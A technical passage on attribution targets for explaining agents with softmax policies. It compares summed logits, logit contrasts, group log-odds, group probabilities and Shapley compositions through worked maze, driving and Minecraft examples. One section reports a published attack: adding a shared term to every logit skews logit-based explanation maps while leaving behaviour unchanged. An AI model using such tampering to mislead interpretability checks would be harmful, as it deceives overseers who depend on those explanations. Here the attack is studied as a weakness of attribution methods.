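Other shifts can produce any credits. Adding $\tfrac{11}{3}c - 4w$ to every logit gives cheese a credit of 10 and the wall a credit of −10, and again leaves the policy unchanged. The same method works for any network and any feature that differs between baseline and input. The term added to every logit is linear in that feature, and is scaled so that its change from baseline to input equals the desired credit minus the current credit, divided by $|G|$.

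A weighted sum of logits depends only on the policy if and only if its weights $\lambda_a$ sum to zero. This condition is necessary because adding 1 to every logit changes the weighted sum by $\sum_a \lambda_a$ but leaves the policy the same.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, take the logarithm of the softmax formula, which gives

$$z_a = \ln \pi_a + A(x), \qquad A(x) = \ln \sum_b e^{z_b}.$$

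The log-normaliser $A(x)$ is the same for every output. Hence

$$\sum_a \lambda_a z_a = \sum_a \lambda_a \ln \pi_a + A(x) \sum_a \lambda_a,$$

and if the weights sum to zero, the last term vanishes and only the probabilities remain.

The weights for summed logits add up to $|G|$, so summed logits never meet the condition, even for a group of one. The same formula shows what they measure:

$$\sum_{a \in G} z_a = \ln \prod_{a \in G} \pi_a + |G|\,A(x).$$

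The first term is the logarithm of the product of the members' probabilities, and the second is the log-normaliser counted once per member. In the maze example, the first term falls by 4.09 between the baseline and the situation with cheese and wall, while the second rises by 5.09, so the summed logits rise by 1. The product of the three left probabilities shrinks to about a sixtieth of its baseline value, even though the agent becomes more likely to go left. This is possible because the probability of going left is the sum of the three probabilities, which can rise while their product falls.

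All of this relies on the softmax. Some agents instead output predictions of future reward. Adding a constant to all of these outputs would change the predictions, so their common level is meaningful.

### Identical behaviour, different explanations

Sundararajan and colleagues motivate implementation invariance with architectures that have more degrees of freedom than are needed to represent the function, so training can produce different parameters for the same function. A softmax layer is a simple case because it uses $K$ logits to produce probabilities with only $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

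Integrated gradients on summed logits still satisfies the axiom, which compares targets rather than policies. This does little to help someone who wants to know why an agent acted as it did, because two agents with the same policy can get opposite explanations. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, conclude that integrated gradients should use only the probabilities. They also warn that two training runs could produce equally good networks with the same probabilities but very different logit maps.

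The softmax affects attribution scores even without a shift, as the coin-and-monster game showed. Practitioners sometimes assume that the choice between logits and probabilities doesn't matter. *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*, part of the documentation for Inseq, a library for explaining language models, states that the softmax has no effect on the scores. Inseq does use the probability by default, which avoids the shift problem.

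In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) studied the effect of adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit of an image classifier. For any $g$, this adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit's gradient but leaves the training loss and its gradient unchanged. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

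This puzzled them, because in ordinary classifiers the gradients of the logits usually do highlight sensible parts of the image. They hypothesize that a classifier's logits also work as a rough model of the data, with $e^{z_a}$ proportional to the probability density of seeing image $x$ together with class $a$. The better this hidden model fits real images, the more sensible the gradients should look.

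To test this, they trained four versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained normally, one to improve the hidden model, one to worsen it, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean colour and measured the remaining accuracy. The gradients from the improved and penalised versions were best at finding unimportant pixels, and those from the worsened version were worst. Accuracy doesn't explain the result, since the worsened version classified 74.87% of test images correctly and the improved one 72.20%.

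They also used each version's gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network. Gradients from the improved and penalised versions worked better than the ordinary network's own. This fits the idea that much of a logit's gradient reflects the data rather than how its own network decides. If the hypothesis is right, the log-normaliser $A(x)$ is, up to a constant, the log density of the image. Summed logits would then partly measure how typical an input looks, counted once for each member of the group. Whether this holds for agents is an open question, because the experiments covered only gradients in image classifiers.

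A shift can also be deliberate. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The classifier's probabilities and their Grad-CAM maps didn't change, but the maps for the logits now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze.

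More training wouldn't remove the added term. The loss depends only on the action probabilities, which the term doesn't change, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the term is zero. The same is true of any agent trained with such a loss. Anyone who can edit a shared model could therefore distort its logit explanations without changing its behaviour.

Zero-sum weights protect against an exact shift, but a network's gradients can also change a lot while its outputs barely change. Srinivas and Fleuret show this for the loss by adding a sine wave with a tiny height and a very high frequency. Integrated gradients can also be affected. The Shapley value with a single baseline is safer because it uses only the target's values. Changing each value by at most $\epsilon$ changes each credit by at most $2\epsilon$.

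### Comparing logits with each other

The easiest repair is to explain one logit minus another, so that the weights, +1 and −1, sum to zero. The researcher who analysed the grid-world agent with correlated left and right logits did this and called the difference a preference direction. For example, one part of that network multiplies a numerical code for the object straight ahead by 0.27 and a code for its colour by −0.742. A wall (codes 2 and 5) therefore contributes −3.17 to the preference for going forward over turning right, while the goal (codes 8 and 1) contributes +1.42.

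One logit difference describes the whole policy when an agent has only two actions. If the actions are forward, right and left, the difference between forward and right ignores left, so a feature that raised forward and right equally at the expense of left would get no credit. This omission mattered little in the grid world because the logits for left and right mostly moved together. In general, $K$ outputs have $K-1$ independent differences. The Minecraft agent has 8,640 independent differences and more than 37 million pairs of outputs that could be compared.

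When outputs are grouped, taking a logit difference also requires choosing one output to represent the group. In the maze example, cheese contributes +3 and the wall 0 to the difference between L1 and U, while cheese contributes −2 and the wall +1 to the difference between L2 and U. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither difference, but cheese favours going left in the first and counts against it in the second.

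Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, propose a repair for any number of classes. They subtract a feature's mean credit over all outputs from its credit for each one:

$$\phi'_i(z_a) = \phi_i(z_a) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_b \phi_i(z_b).$$

The output being explained now has weight $1 - 1/K$ and each of the others has weight $-1/K$, so the weights sum to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method, justifies this on the grounds that a feature that contributes equally to every class has no effect on the probabilities and should get no credit.

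An analyst can do this with the stored table. In the maze example, the mean credits over all four outputs are −0.25 for cheese and 0.5 for the wall. Subtracting three times these means from the summed credits leaves −0.25 for cheese and 0.5 for the wall, so three quarters of the original credits came from the average over all outputs. But cheese still has the wrong sign, so the shift problem can't be the only fault.

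Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, keep all the information about the policy. They argue that only the relative sizes of the probabilities matter, and describe $K$ probabilities with $K-1$ coordinates, each built from logarithms of ratios. For three outputs, one possible pair is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \ln \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\, \ln \frac{\sqrt{\pi_1 \pi_2}}{\pi_3}.$$

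Both are combinations of log-probabilities whose coefficients sum to zero. Adding a constant to every logit therefore leaves them unchanged, and the same combinations of logits have the same values. Together they determine the policy. However, each feature now has $K-1$ credits instead of one, which is manageable for three actions but unreadable for thousands.

### Duplicate outputs and unequal groups

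Cheese gets the wrong sign in the maze example because its effect of −2 counts twice, once for L2 and once for L3. These outputs have the same logit and do the same thing, so we can replace them with a single output that has their combined probability. Its logit is

$$\ln\bigl(2e^{-2c + w}\bigr) = -2c + w + \ln 2.$$

The summed left logits are then $c + w + \ln 2$, and the credits are +1 for cheese and +1 for the wall. The agent goes left as often as before in every situation, but the credit for cheese has changed sign.

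The same thing happens in reverse when a designer adds copies of an output. If $m$ copies share one output's probability equally, each copy's logit is $\ln m$ lower than the original's. This constant doesn't affect the attribution, but the sum now counts the features' influence on that logit $m$ times. With $m$ copies in place of L2 and L3, the credits are $3 - 2m$ for cheese and $m$ for the wall, so five copies would give −7 and 5. Summed logits therefore lack splitting invariance, the property that attributions stay the same when several copies share one output's probability.

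Zero-sum weights don't restore this property. After subtracting the means, cheese gets a credit of −0.25 with two copies and +0.33 with one. Using the group's mean logit instead of the sum doesn't help either, because it only divides the credits by the number of members. The problem is that summed logits count each output once, and the number of outputs often depends on how someone designed the output layer. If an analyst merges all three left outputs by their combined probability and compares the result with U, the target is the group log-odds, which gives cheese positive credit.

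Unequal group sizes also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a feature raises every logit in the 15-output maze network by 1, which has no effect on the policy. With summed logits as the target, the feature gets credit of 3 for going left, 1 for going up and 7 for doing nothing. In a chart of these numbers, the feature would appear mostly to make the agent stand still.

Subtracting one group's sum from another's removes the effect of $c$ only if the groups have the same size. In the four-output example, the weights for the left sum minus the logit of U add up to 3 − 1 = 2, so adding $c$ to every logit changes the attribution to cheese from −1 to +1. Dividing each sum by its group's size before subtracting makes the weights sum to zero and gives the balance between the two groups.

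### The case for summed logits

Despite these faults, summed logits have advantages. They take little compute if the analyst knows the group in advance, and the credits for smaller groups add up exactly to the credits for the larger group they form. Unlike probabilities, summed logits also aren't capped at 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a probability computed by applying a sigmoid, the two-class version of the softmax, to the logit $x_1 + x_2$. When $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets a credit of 0.5. When both features are 100, each gets only 0.25, even though each adds twice as much to the logit as $x_1$ did before. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability.

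The difference can be large for a confident agent. If a feature raises an action's probability from 0.9999 to 0.999999, its credit on the probability scale is about 0.0001, even though the odds have grown a hundredfold.

Methods that use the gradient only at the input are hit even harder. Cai shows that a Grad-CAM map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. With $E_k$ for the logit map of class $k$, before negative regions are set to zero, the map for the probability of class $a$ is

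$$\pi_a \sum_{k \neq a} \pi_k\,(E_a - E_k).$$

When $\pi_a$ is close to 1, every other $\pi_k$ is close to 0 and the probability map fades. In one of Cai's examples, a network recognises an axolotl with a probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1, and only the logit map locates the animal.

Cai's solution is to add the logit to the log-probability. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the log-probability unchanged, but it changes the logit, and therefore the sum, by that constant. The difference between the top two logits would avoid both problems, but it would leave out the other classes.

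*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods which integrate gradients along a path do better with logits than with probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for these methods, since integrating along a path already deals with vanishing gradients. Both can be right if shifts common to all logits are usually too small in ordinary networks to spoil the attribution maps. But the benchmark doesn't help when someone has tampered with a network, and a good result for single logits doesn't justify summing several of them.

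Most of these advantages belong to logits in general, and an analyst can keep them by using weights that sum to zero. Summing also gives every member of the group equal weight, however rarely the agent picks it. In the situation with cheese and wall, L1 has a probability of 0.92 and L2 and L3 have 0.017 each, yet all three have the same weight. This can be useful in a safety review, where a feature that raises the logits of several dangerous commands the agent almost never issues deserves attention before any of them becomes likely.

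Giving every logit equal weight also means counting logits that training has barely constrained. When a network learns by imitating examples with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the output's predicted probability minus its target probability. For an output that never occurs in the examples, the target is zero, so the gradient is only about 0.00005 when the logit is 10 below the log-normaliser. Training then does little to determine whether the logit sits 10 or 30 below, but a feature that lowers it from 10 below to 30 below reduces the summed logits by 20.

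Small effects add up in a large group. The Minecraft agent has 4,320 joint outputs that include the attack key. Suppose a tree raises the logit of the combination the agent actually uses by 5 and lowers each of the other 4,319 by 0.01. The summed logits fall by about 38, so the tree gets a large negative credit for attacking, even though it makes the agent attack more. Checking the separate credits in the stored table before adding them would show this, because the one large positive entry belongs to the combination the agent uses.

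## Group probabilities, log-odds and contrasts as targets

An agent goes left whenever it picks any of its left outputs, so the probability of going left is the sum of those outputs' probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its logit. Summing the logits instead leaves out the exponentials, so a feature that makes the agent go left more often can receive negative credit for going left. A target that keeps the exponentials weights each output by how often the agent uses it.

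### How much each output counts

The log-sum-exp of an action group $G$ is the logarithm of its added exponentials:

$$\ell_G = \ln \sum_{a \in G} e^{z_a}.$$

It is never below the group's largest logit and never more than $\ln|G|$ above it, so it behaves like a smooth maximum. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_G}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\sum_{a \in G} e^{z_a}\, \partial z_a/\partial x_i}{\sum_{b \in G} e^{z_b}} = \sum_{a \in G} \frac{\pi_a}{P_G}\, \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}.$$

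The weight $\pi_a/P_G$ is output $a$'s share of the group's probability. The shares add up to 1, so the weighted sum is an average of the members' gradients that gives the most weight to the outputs the agent is most likely to choose.

This makes a big difference in large groups. In the Minecraft example, a tree raised the logit of the attack combination in use by 5 and lowered the logits of 4,319 others by 0.01 each, so the summed logits fell by 38. If the combination in use held 90% of the attack probability before the tree appeared, the log-sum-exp rises by $\ln(0.9e^{5} + 0.1e^{-0.01}) = 4.90$.

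On its own, the log-sum-exp still has the shift problem, because adding $\delta(x)$ to every logit adds $\delta(x)$ to $\ell_G$. Subtracting the log-sum-exp of all the other outputs removes it, and the result is the group log-odds. To see this, divide $P_G$ by $1 - P_G$. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

$$\Lambda_G = \ln \frac{P_G}{1 - P_G} = \ln \frac{\sum_{a \in G} e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b \notin G} e^{z_b}} = \ell_G - \ell_{\bar G},$$

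where $\bar G$ contains every output outside $G$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \Lambda_G}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{a \in G} \frac{\pi_a}{P_G}\, \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{b \notin G} \frac{\pi_b}{1 - P_G}\, \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i},$$

the average inside the group minus the average outside it. A feature that raises all logits equally raises both averages equally and gets no credit. To compare left with right and ignore everything else, an analyst can use the outputs of the right group $H$ in the second sum. The target is then the contrast $\ln(P_G/P_H)$.

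The group probability is a function of the log-odds, $P_G = 1/(1 + e^{-\Lambda_G})$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dP_G}{d\Lambda_G} = \frac{e^{-\Lambda_G}}{(1 + e^{-\Lambda_G})^2} = P_G(1 - P_G), \qquad \frac{\partial P_G}{\partial x_i} = P_G(1 - P_G)\, \frac{\partial \Lambda_G}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $P_G(1-P_G)$ is the same for every feature, so at any one input the two targets rank the features identically. The factor is 0.25 when $P_G = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $P_G = 0.99$.

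Like summed logits, both targets need only one gradient per point on the path if the analyst knows the group in advance.

### Credits for the cheese and the wall

In the maze example, the left logits are $3c$ for L1 and $-2c + w$ for both L2 and L3, and the logit of U is always 0. Since $e^0 = 1$, the odds of going left are just the sum of the three left exponentials. The Shapley value with a single baseline needs the target for each set of features:

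| Features present | Odds of going left | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ | 1.099 | 0.7500 |
| Cheese | $e^3 + 2e^{-2} = 20.356$ | 3.013 | 0.9532 |
| Wall | $1 + 2e = 6.437$ | 1.862 | 0.8655 |
| Cheese and wall | $e^3 + 2e^{-1} = 20.821$ | 3.036 | 0.9542 |

Averaging over the two orders of joining gives these credits for the log-odds:

$$\phi_{\text{cheese}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(3.013 - 1.099) + (3.036 - 1.862)\bigr] = 1.54,$$

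$$\phi_{\text{wall}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1.862 - 1.099) + (3.036 - 3.013)\bigr] = 0.39.$$

For the group probability,

$$\phi_{\text{cheese}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.9532 - 0.7500) + (0.9542 - 0.8655)\bigr] = 0.146,$$

$$\phi_{\text{wall}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8655 - 0.7500) + (0.9542 - 0.9532)\bigr] = 0.058.$$

The balance between left and up is the mean left logit minus the logit of U:

$$\frac{3c + 2(-2c + w)}{3} - 0 = -\frac{c}{3} + \frac{2w}{3}.$$

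This is linear, so the credits are the coefficients, −1/3 for the cheese and +2/3 for the wall.

Log-odds credits can also be read as factors on the odds. The cheese multiplies the odds by $e^{1.54} \approx 4.7$ and the wall by $e^{0.39} \approx 1.5$, which raises the odds from a baseline of 3 to 20.8.

| Target | Cheese | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Summed left logits | −1 | 2 |
| Balance between left and up | −0.33 | 0.67 |
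| Group log-odds | 1.54 | 0.39 |
| Group probability | 0.146 | 0.058 |

The balance and the log-odds have the same gradient at the baseline, −1/3 for the cheese and 2/3 for the wall, because each left output has a third of the group's probability there. But with both features present, L1 has 96.5% of the group's probability, and the gradient of the log-odds for the cheese is $0.965 \times 3 - 0.035 \times 2 = 2.82$. The gradient of the log-odds weights each left output by its current share of the group's probability, while the balance always weights each by one third.

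Integrated gradients follows a path through all the intermediate shares. The cheese lowers the log-odds for the first 7% of the path and raises them after that. Its total credit is 1.67, compared with 0.27 for the wall. When the target is the probability, the cheese gets 0.163 and the wall gets 0.041.

### Where log-odds and probability disagree

The group probability and its log-odds rank features identically at any one input, but an attribution averages over many inputs, and the factor $P_G(1-P_G)$ that relates the two targets' gradients varies among them. Along the maze path, it falls from 0.19 to 0.04. The probability therefore gives more weight than the log-odds to changes made where $P_G$ is closer to 0.5.

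With only two features and a single baseline, this can't reverse the Shapley ranking. Subtracting one credit from the other gives

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}),$$

and because the probability rises whenever the log-odds rise, the difference has the same sign for both targets. A third feature is enough to break this. Suppose a driving agent either brakes or drives on, and its log-odds of braking are

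$$\Lambda = d + 4p + 4ip,$$

where $d$ is 1 in dim light, $p$ is 1 if there is a pedestrian ahead and $i$ is 1 if the road is icy. Each feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the situation under study. Ice matters only if there is a pedestrian.

| Target | Dim light | Ice | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of braking | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Probability of braking | 0.117 | 0.005 | 0.377 |

Ice gets twice as much credit as dim light on the log-odds scale, but less than a tenth as much on the probability scale. Once the agent has seen a pedestrian, it brakes with probability 0.982, so ice can raise that probability by at most 0.018. Dim light can raise an undecided agent's probability of braking from 0.5 to 0.73.

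With integrated gradients, changing the target from log-odds to probability can reverse the ranking of features, even when there are only two. If the log-odds are $\Lambda = 3x_1 + 4x_2^3$ and both features go from 0 to 1, the log-odds credits are 3 and 4, but the probability credits are about 0.35 and 0.15. The second feature increases the log-odds mostly late on the path, when the agent is already nearly certain, and so raises the probability less.

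Neither ranking is an error. Someone asking what made the agent brake this time may care little about ice, but someone asking how strongly the network responds to ice would miss that response on the probability scale. Log-odds have the opposite weakness, since they treat a rise from 0.9999 to 0.999999 as slightly larger than a rise from 0.5 to 0.99.

### Copies of an output

Splitting invariance, which summed logits lack, is easy to prove for the group probability. Replace output $a$ in $G$ by $m$ copies that take fractions $s_1, \dots, s_m$ of its probability, where the fractions sum to 1. The copies have logits $z_a + \ln s_j$, and

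$$\sum_{j=1}^m e^{z_a + \ln s_j} = e^{z_a} \sum_{j=1}^m s_j = e^{z_a}.$$

The sum of exponentials in the group is unchanged at every input, and so are $P_G$ and $\Lambda_G$. An attribution that depends only on the target's values or gradients therefore also stays the same. This holds even if the fractions vary with the input, as when an agent chooses one copy more often in daylight and another at night. The same argument applies to copies of outputs outside the group.

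Some targets, such as summed logits, mean logits and balances, give every logit in a group the same weight, which depends only on the sizes of the groups. Suppose $G$ contains outputs 1 and 2, with $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, and both features go from 0 to 1. If the weight in $G$ is $\lambda$, each feature gets a credit of $\lambda$.

If we split output 1 into $m$ equal copies, each with logit $x_1 - \ln m$, and call the new weight $\lambda'$, the first feature gets $m\lambda'$ and the second gets $\lambda'$. Both credits stay the same only if $m\lambda' = \lambda$ and $\lambda' = \lambda$, which is impossible for $m > 1$ unless both weights are zero. No rule based on group size alone can fix this, because the ratio between the credits has changed from 1 to $m$.

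In the maze, when the target is the balance between left and up, the cheese's credit is 1/2 if the analyst merges L2 and L3, −1/3 if the two outputs are kept separate, and close to −2 if there are many copies of them. The log-odds credits are 1.54 and 0.39 in all three cases, provided the copies split the same total probability.

Weights based on probability work better. An analyst can take each output's share of the group's probability at the input under study and use those shares as fixed weights. If an output is split into copies that each take a constant fraction of its probability, the copies divide its weight and the credits stay the same. In the maze, these weights give the cheese 2.82 and the wall 0.04. The sign is right, but the credits add up to 2.86, while the log-odds rise by only 1.94. A linear target does not account for how the shares changed on the way to that input.

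### Shapley compositions

Log-odds compare one group with all the others combined. To explain the whole policy, Noé and colleagues give each feature a probability distribution instead of a single number. They call this distribution a Shapley composition, because in statistics a composition is a list of positive parts with a fixed total.

Their method replaces the usual arithmetic with operations from compositional data analysis, which the statistician John Aitchison developed for data such as the proportions of minerals in a rock:

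- To add two compositions, multiply them part by part and rescale the result so that it sums to 1.
- To multiply a composition by a number $\alpha$, raise every part to the power $\alpha$ and rescale.
- The uniform composition plays the role of zero, since adding it changes nothing.

These are ordinary addition and multiplication on logits, ignoring any shift common to all of them. The Shapley formula then works as before. With a single baseline and the four maze outputs L1, L2, L3 and U, the cheese's composition is (0.941, 0.006, 0.006, 0.047) and the wall's is (0.134, 0.366, 0.366, 0.134). The cheese therefore favours L1, and the wall favours L2 and L3.

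Noé and colleagues prove that the Shapley composition is the only division of the change in the distribution that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency. The proof uses the $D - 1$ log-ratio coordinates introduced earlier for $D$ classes. It breaks every game into simple games, each with a fixed value in one coordinate when all the features in a certain set are present, and zero otherwise. In a simple game, symmetry gives the features in the set equal credit, efficiency fixes their total, and features outside the set get no credit. Linearity extends the result to all games.

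The theorem does not follow from the three axioms it lists, linearity, symmetry and efficiency, but it holds if the null-player axiom is added. Dividing the whole change equally among all features, whether or not they matter, also satisfies those three. The proof rules out this equal division by giving nothing to the features outside the set, and that step uses the null-player axiom. Beechey and colleagues make the same mistake when they remark that the null-player axiom follows from the other three, but their own uniqueness result lists all four.

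Noé and colleagues explain why a classifier assigned one iris flower to the species *versicolor*. The length of each composition, measured in the coordinates above, gives the strength of the feature's effect, which is 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The direction shows which species' weights rise and fall. Petal length had almost no effect on the weight of *virginica*, one of the two rejected species. With separate Shapley values for each species, a reader would have to combine three charts to see this.

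For more classes, the paper examines a few coordinates at a time, each of which can be a balance between two groups of classes. In a test with ten handwritten digits, it groups the digits by how similarly the classifier treats them. One resulting balance compares 1 with 7 and 8, where 7 and 8 each get half the weight of 1, however likely they are. The paper also suggests grouping classes by meaning where possible, such as into left-wing and right-wing parties.

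For agents with duplicate outputs, it matters whether the analyst merges the outputs before or after computing the compositions. Adding up the left parts of the two maze compositions afterwards gives 0.953 for the cheese and 0.866 for the wall, or odds of 20.4 and 6.4. Together these would multiply the odds of going left by 131, but the true factor is 6.9. Merging the left outputs first leaves only two parts in each composition, and the result is the same as attributing the group log-odds. The factors are then 4.7 and 1.5, and their product is correct.

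### Adding parts or taking balances

Compositional statisticians have argued for years about how to compare groups of parts. Egozcue and Pawlowsky-Glahn (2005), in *Groups of Parts and Their Balances in Compositional Data Analysis*, define a balance by the geometric means of the groups. For an agent's outputs, it is

$$B(G,H) = \sqrt{\frac{|G|\,|H|}{|G| + |H|}}\; \ln \frac{\bigl(\prod_{a \in G} \pi_a\bigr)^{1/|G|}}{\bigl(\prod_{b \in H} \pi_b\bigr)^{1/|H|}}.$$

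The logarithm is the mean logit of $G$ minus the mean logit of $H$, since the softmax denominators cancel. The factor in front of it only changes the scale. In the maze, this factor is $\sqrt{3/4}$, which changes the credits from −1/3 and 2/3 to −0.29 and 0.58.

The case for balances is mainly mathematical. An analyst can choose $D - 1$ of them that together describe the whole composition without redundancy and preserve the distances of Aitchison's geometry. Standard statistical methods then work on them directly. Adding parts, or amalgamation, doesn't fit that geometry because the logarithm of a sum isn't a sum of logarithms. *Amalgamations in a hierarchy as a way of variable selection* (2025) quotes a textbook by Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues: "Amalgamation is incompatible with the techniques presented in this book".

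Balances also show changes in small parts more clearly than sums do. If one part makes up 70% of a rock and another makes up 0.06%, even a tenfold rise in the smaller part is hard to see in their sum.

Michael Greenacre and several co-authors have argued for sums. Greenacre and Grunsky (2019), in *The isometric logratio transformation in compositional data analysis*, start with invented data on how 50 groups of consumers divide their drinking among spirits, beer and wine. They ask whether spirits take a larger share when people drink more beer relative to wine. The relationship is clear when they use the logarithm of spirits/(beer + wine) ($p < 0.0001$), but disappears when they use the balance between spirits and the other two ($p = 0.79$). They also describe a data set in which the balance produces a significant relationship that the shares themselves don't have.

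The difference in mean logits between two groups of outputs can change even when the probability of each group stays the same. Suppose an agent has two left outputs with probability 0.44 each and a right output with probability 0.12. A feature then changes the left outputs to 0.176 and 0.704. The total probability of going left is still 0.88, but the geometric mean of the left outputs falls from 0.44 to 0.352, and the difference in mean logits between left and right falls by 0.22. Attribution based on this difference would give the feature negative credit for going left, although it only changed how the probability was split between the left outputs.

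Greenacre and Grunsky's (2021) second objection to balances, in *A comparison of isometric and amalgamation logratio balances in compositional data analysis*, concerns rare parts. In 87 samples of glacial sediment from the Swiss Alps, manganese oxide makes up 0.06% on average. Adding it to a group of two other oxides lowers the group's geometric mean from 0.171 to 0.024 and changes the pattern across samples, while the sum barely changes. They still call balances a useful reference for their theoretical properties.

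Zeros are worse, because a single zero part makes the geometric mean zero. *GeoCoDA* (2023), a workflow for geochemical data, lists avoiding this problem among the advantages of sums. The same problem arises in agents that can't take every action in every situation. Programs often block an illegal action by setting its logit to a huge negative number such as $-10^9$. If the baseline blocks a different action from the input, the balance changes by hundreds of millions. Blocked outputs don't affect the group log-odds as long as the agent can still choose at least one output inside the group and one outside it.

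One argument for ratios of parts doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's list of actions is complete. Aitchison wanted results for a set of parts to stay the same whichever other parts a study measured, a property called subcompositional coherence. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, argue that approximate coherence is enough. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, go further and say that coherence is irrelevant if the list of parts is complete, as with the activities that fill a 24-hour day, and that analysts can then use the original proportions without taking logarithms.

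An agent's policy is complete in this sense, since its probabilities cover everything the agent can do. Greenacre and Erb point out that the only way to add a part to a complete composition is to subdivide an existing one. For an agent, that means splitting an output into copies, which leaves summed probabilities unchanged. In their data on how 980 people spent their days, 47.6% of the entries are zero. They could analyse the proportions as they were, but had to replace every zero with five minutes before taking logarithms.

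The dispute mixes two choices that are separate for an agent: whether to combine a group's outputs by a sum or a geometric mean, and whether to explain the result on a logarithmic scale. Greenacre and Grunsky defend sums with logarithms, which give the group log-odds or the contrast between two groups. Greenacre and Erb defend sums without logarithms, which give the group probability.

For the first choice, the case for sums is stronger, because the sum of the left outputs' probabilities is the probability of going left, while their geometric mean isn't the probability of anything the agent does. Balances are still useful for checking whether a feature raises the members of a group in general, including those the agent rarely picks, but the analyst should merge exact duplicates first.

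The practical difference may be small when someone uses a full set of comparisons. For the ten oxides in the sediment data, Greenacre and Grunsky found that logarithms of ratios of sums captured 99.97% of the variation that a full set of balances captures. But an attribution usually explains one comparison at a time, and the drinks example shows how much the two measures can differ on just one.

### Action probabilities in reinforcement learning

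The framework of Beechey and colleagues, which averages an action's probability over the situations that match the known features, extends directly to groups. For a set $C$ of known features, the payoff for output $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr],$$

where $S$ is a situation drawn at the frequency with which the agent meets it. Averages of sums are sums of averages, so

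$$\sum_{a \in G} \tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P_G(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the payoff for the whole group. The Shapley value is linear in the payoff, so a feature's credit for the group is the sum of its credits for the outputs in the group.

Log-odds don't fit this framework as easily. The analyst has to decide whether to average the log-odds over situations or take the log-odds of the average probability. Suppose the agent goes left with probability 0.99 in half of the matching situations and 0.5 in the other half. The average log-odds are 2.30, but the log-odds of the average probability are 1.07. Log-odds are also infinite when an agent acts with certainty, as both vehicles in the road-sign example do when they see the whole sign and turn right with probability 1. The probability credits in that example are still finite.

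Beechey and colleagues also explain outcomes, meaning the total reward the agent can expect. This target is a single number, so no outputs need grouping. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the expected reward is 8 whatever the vehicle can see. Neither feature gets credit for the outcome, although both get credit for vehicle B's turn. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map. The expected reward is 9 if vehicle B sees either part of the sign and 4 if it sees neither, so each feature gets 2.5.

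For continuous actions, such as the torque on a pendulum, the probability of any exact value is usually zero, so an attribution can instead explain the mean action. An analyst could still form a group such as "all torques to the left". If the torque is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, and negative values point left, the group probability is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The mean is then similar to the log-odds as a target, since it determines the group probability but doesn't level off as that probability approaches 1.

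Exact credits take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the average policy when some features are hidden and another to predict the credits of every feature for every action. They then correct the credits for each action by spreading any shortfall equally over the features. The corrected credits have the right total for each action, and also when summed over a group of actions. Errors for individual features can still accumulate over thousands of outputs, which is a reason to train on the group probability directly if the group is known.

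### One action against the rest

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, use a different kind of contrast. Their method, SARFA, scores each feature by removing it and comparing the agent's action values before and after. An action value is the reward the agent expects if it takes that action. SARFA turns these values into relative preferences with a softmax, and measures two things:

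- *Specificity* is the drop $\Delta p$ in the preference for the chosen action. In a chess position where removing the white queen makes all moves worse by about the same amount, the queen scores low.
- *Relevance* is high if the preferences among the other actions stay the same. SARFA calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between those preferences after and before the removal, leaving out the chosen action, and sets $K = 1/(1 + D)$.

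SARFA's score is the harmonic mean $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$, which is low if either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low. In a study, forty chess players solved 72% of puzzles when they saw SARFA's maps and 57% when they saw no map.

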